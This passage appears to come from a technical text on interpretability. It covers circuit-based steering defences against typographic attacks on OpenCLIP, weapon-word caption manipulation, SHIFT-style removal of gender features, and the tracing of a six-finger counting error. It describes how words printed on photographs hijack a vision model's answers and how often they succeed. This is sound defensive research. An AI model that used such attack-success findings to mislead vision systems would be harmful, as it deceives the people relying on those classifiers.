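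### Steering along an attack circuit

Żukowska and colleagues tested a defence on a larger scale, using OpenCLIP and all the ImageNet classes. They first measured how often each of 29 words changed the model's answer when added to a photograph. Some, such as "orange" and "espresso", worked on around half the photographs or more, while "projectile" almost never worked. They kept 13 effective words and used Vi-CD to find a circuit for the attack by comparing the same photographs with and without the text. They also cite *Dyslexify*, by Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), as another defence based on CLIP's internal mechanism.

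To weaken the attack, they used steering, which subtracts an unwanted direction from a component's output. For each component in the circuit, they scaled its outputs with and without the text to the same length, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many images. The result is a direction v that represents the text. When the model processes a new image, the program changes the component's output h at each patch to

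h − α × ReLU(c) × v, where c = (h · v) / (v · v)

Here c measures how much of the text direction the output contains, and α is the strength of the steering. Suppose h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 1). Then c is (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2. With α = 1, the output becomes (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), which has nothing left in the direction (1, 1). The part of the output at right angles to v stays the same. If c is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero and the output does not change.

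The averages over the attack words, before and after steering, were:

| Layout of the text | Attack success | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Along the border ("bezel") | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength at which attack success had fallen by 90%, so the fall itself is less informative than it looks. The experiment really measures how much accuracy on clean photographs the model loses at that strength. It loses a little over one percentage point for large and small text, and about seven points for border text.

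Blocking the attack also doesn't restore all the accuracy lost to the text. One large word lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 34.7%, and steering raised it to 50.0%, recovering about 69% of the loss. For border text, steering recovered 47%. Some photographs that no longer produce the attack word must therefore produce another wrong answer. The text may hide part of the scene, or the steering may remove information that the model needs.

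Before steering, all three layouts have almost the same success rate, near 39%, although border text was usually much more effective than one large word when Żukowska and colleagues measured the words separately. For "church", border text succeeded 75% of the time and one large word 49%, but in the steering experiment border text also starts at about 48%. They may have tested all three defences on photographs with one large word. If so, the bottom row measures how well a defence built from border text transfers to a different layout, and its larger side effects are unsurprising.

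Control experiments give the best evidence that the circuit matters and that the defence doesn't work simply by disturbing the model. Żukowska and colleagues applied the same procedure to random sets of edges, each the same size as the circuit. Accuracy fell about as much as with the circuit, but attack success fell much less. When they chose only edges outside the circuit, the attack weakened only once the model's general performance had collapsed, and strong steering up to the middle layers made the attack more successful than before.

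However, the controls are weaker evidence about individual connections than the word "edge" suggests. Steering changes a component's output, and every later component that reads from the residual stream receives that change. If a head has one edge in the circuit and ten outside it, steering affects all eleven. Random sets of edges will also involve many of the same components as the circuit. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a random tenth of the edges would include at least one edge from about two thirds of the heads. This overlap may be why random edges helped at all. Testing an individual connection would require subtracting the text direction from only one receiver's input.

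### Weapon words in captions

Żukowska and colleagues also tried to defend OpenCLIP against manipulated captions. The model has to pick the right caption for a photograph from a large pool. The RoCOCO benchmark inserts words for dangerous things, such as weapons, into some of the captions, and a vulnerable model will match these to photographs of harmless scenes. While the model processes the photograph, the defence steers against the circuits it uses to recognise rifles, assault rifles and revolvers.

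Before steering, the model ranked a manipulated caption among the top results for 11.7% of the harmless photographs. Steering along the three weapon circuits lowered this to between 4.9% and 5.7%, but steering along random edges also lowered it, to between 8.8% and 9.2%. The reduction from random edges was about 40% as large, so only the remaining 60% or so of the reduction from the weapon circuits is evidence that those circuits have a specific effect.

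The share of photographs whose correct caption ranked first also rose slightly, from 40.4% to between 42.0% and 43.5%. Żukowska and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence does no harm. Random edges also raised the share, to between 41.5% and 42.0%, so part of the gain is probably unrelated to weapons.

They attribute this to traces of danger-related concepts in the model's representation of a harmless photograph, which make the manipulated captions fit better. This may be true, but the improvement alone doesn't establish it, because random edges can produce so much of it. A more direct test would be to measure the weapon direction in the harmless photographs and check whether those with the most of it are the ones the model matches to manipulated captions.

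### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A related experiment on a language model went further in one respect, by looking for the unwanted features without examples that isolate them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fitted gender and profession equally well, and the classifier could have learned either.

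Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the sparse-autoencoder features that contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, by estimating the effect of setting each one to zero.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

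Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Yin, Wei and colleagues later repeated the experiment on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

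In the table below, "gender" is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Model | Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| | SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
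| | SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% |
| | SHIFT and retraining | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| | SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| | SHIFT and retraining | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |

In all three models, removing the features nearly eliminated the influence of gender. On Pythia-70M this was also enough to make the classifier good at recognising professions, but on the Gemma models it helped much less until the researchers retrained the classifier. The information about professions must still have been there, because retraining recovered it. The explanation is probably the same as in the wolf example, where the remaining input was good enough but the rest of the formula was still set for a sum that included snow.

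SHIFT needed sparse-autoencoder features to work. Marks and colleagues also tried it with neurons but gave up because almost none were interpretable enough for a person to judge. They then used the balanced data, which SHIFT itself never uses, to select 55 neurons, but accuracy still reached only 75.5% on professions and 41.5% for the worst group.

SHIFT deletes features entirely instead of cutting only their connections to one answer. This is acceptable for a classifier trained for one task, where a gender feature has no other use. A general vision model might use the same feature for other tasks, so there we would need to cut only the connections to the affected answer.

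### When a repair works for the wrong reason

It is tempting to conclude from a successful repair that the researchers had found the cause. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the score for "wolf" is

wolf = ears + snow

and the score for "husky" is always 2.5 on photographs of this husky. Its ears contribute 1. Snow contributes 2 in light snow and 3 in deep snow, and the model gives whichever answer has the higher score:

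| Edit | Wolf score in light snow | Answer | Wolf score in deep snow | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Wolf | 4 | Wolf |
| Snow set to zero | 1 | Husky | 1 | Husky |
| Ears set to zero | 2 | Husky | 3 | Wolf |

On photographs with light snow, removing the ear feature corrects the error just as well as removing the snow feature. The intact model would have recognised the same husky on grass, where the wolf score is only 1, so the snow makes the difference. Removing the ear feature only lowers the wolf score enough to hide the error, which returns in deeper snow. Someone who had blamed the ears and tested the edit only on light snow would wrongly consider the matter settled.

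The later experiment on Gemma is a real case of a repair that didn't need a correct causal account. Yin and colleagues were mainly interested in CircuitLasso, their own method that needs less computation. It uses sparse linear regression to predict one set of activations from another with as few connections as possible. Because it only records activations, it couldn't have distinguished toy networks A and B. They note that one of their circuits, for a different task, contains a spurious connection between words ending in "-self" and the idea of hunger or thirst, probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences.

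The repairs by Yin and colleagues were nevertheless as good as SHIFT's. For the profession task, they ranked the features of a single layer by how well they predicted the answer, selected the gender-related ones by hand, and set those to zero. On Gemma-2-2B, this gave an accuracy of 77.5% without retraining and 95.1% with it, while SHIFT reached 72.8% and 94.2%. The computation took 47 seconds, compared with 371 seconds for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading features.

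The classifier takes its input almost directly from these features, so a feature that predicts the answer well is quite likely to be one that the classifier uses. A person then removes everything related to gender, so it hardly matters which gender feature the model computed from which. Choosing features by how well they predict the answer would be much riskier in a deeper circuit, where a snow feature affects the answer through several others.

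A repair is better evidence about the cause when other edits fail. Steering along random edges is therefore a useful comparison, and a stricter one would use edges that are equally active but have low attribution scores. If edits worked better on edges with higher scores, that would be good reason to think the scores identify the cause. Comparing a circuit with random edges is a coarser test because it compares only two groups instead of a range of scores.

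Producing the error, as well as removing it, helps confirm its cause. If snow is the cause, raising the snow feature on a photograph of a husky on grass should make the model answer "wolf". Vi-CD includes a version of this test in its search for attack circuits. Only the edges in the circuit carry values from the photograph with text, and the model must still behave as it does under attack. Together with the steering results, this is fairly strong evidence that the circuit contains what the attack depends on. The traffic-light experiment provides evidence from removal only.

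### A hand with six fingers

Researchers can also trace an error without repairing it, but this leaves more than one explanation open. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that takes images and text and answers in text. When they gave it a picture of a six-fingered hand and the unfinished sentence "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered five.

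To trace the answer, they replaced each of the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the block's output from its input. They scored the links between features by activation times gradient, holding the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for this picture. People then grouped related features by hand.

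They found a direct path from the image to a feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five, and from there to the answer "5". They found no feature for the number six or for six objects. The model's score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The model seems to have recognised a hand and given the usual number of fingers instead of counting. If so, the hand plays the same role as snow does for the wolf.

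Yang and colleagues explain the missing six in two ways. In the main text of *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, they suggest that the model can count objects in pictures, but that strong hand features overwhelm the counting. In the supplement, they lean towards the view that the vision encoder, the part of the model that first processes the picture, never passed on the number of fingers. They had found a feature for groups of three objects in an addition problem, but found no comparable feature for the fingers.

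The two explanations require different repairs. If the count is present but too weak, it might be enough to cut the connection from the hand feature to five. If the count never arrives, the cut would remove the wrong answer without supplying the right one, and the repair would have to improve the vision encoder. Suppressing the feature for hands and five could help to decide between the explanations. If "6" then rises above the other digits, the count was already present in the model.

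Yang and colleagues don't report such an intervention for the fingers. They did one for a picture of Mars. When they suppressed the features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the model's later features and its answer changed accordingly. The Mars experiment shows that their method can find features that affect the model's answer, but it can't confirm the finger circuit.

That a feature for six is absent from the graph is also only weak evidence that the count never arrived. The program adds features to the graph in order of influence and stops when they account for 80% of the total influence. If stronger features had outweighed a feature for six, it would have had little influence and might well have been left out. The transcoders may also have failed to learn a separate feature for six objects.

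Tracing one error this way takes a lot of work. Calculating the graph took about 20 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI processor. Finding what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took another 20 hours of processor time, and people still had to interpret the results.

### How the comparison image limits the search

The earlier example of the banana and the truck showed that the result of swapping activations depends on the second image. This matters a great deal in a search for shortcuts. Suppose the score for "wolf" on a photograph of a husky in the snow is

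wolf = muzzle + snow = 0.6 + 1 = 1.6

and a researcher replaces what one connection carries with its value from a second image:

| Second image | Replacing the muzzle connection | Replacing the snow connection |
|---|---|---|
| The same snow without the dog | Falls by 0.6 | No change |
| The same dog on grass | No change | Falls by 1 |
| Grass without a dog | Falls by 0.6 | Falls by 1 |

Vi-CD's circuits for ordinary classes come from pairs like the first row, so they leave out the snow. Anyone who used such a circuit to check this classifier for shortcuts might find none, even though snow contributes more to the classifier's score than the muzzle does. The circuit could still get a high faithfulness score, because the connections outside it carry values from the second image. That image also shows the snow, so the snow still contributes to the answer.

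The attack circuits avoid this problem because their pairs differ in the text. But Żukowska and colleagues had to know that text caused the unwanted behaviour before they could make such pairs, as did Rajaram and colleagues, who wrote the names of traffic lights on their photographs. A hospital with a faulty lesion classifier could make pairs that differ in whether they show a ruler, but only after someone suspected that rulers were the cause.

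A broader comparison can reveal causes that nobody suspected. In the third row, both connections matter. Setting each feature to zero, as SHIFT does, has a similar effect because any active feature differs from zero. Comparing each feature with its median over a large dataset, as the residual replacement model for vision transformers does, works similarly because most ImageNet photographs contain no snow. But the resulting circuit mixes wanted and unwanted features, and a person has to tell them apart.

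SHIFT's results suggest that people can do this, but Marks and colleagues had built the training set around gender, so they knew what kind of feature to look for when they judged the 67 candidates. The evidence would be more convincing if people who didn't know about the bias had rejected the same features. In a vision model, they could then check each suspicious feature with pairs of photographs that differ only in what the feature seems to represent, such as the same lesion with and without a ruler.
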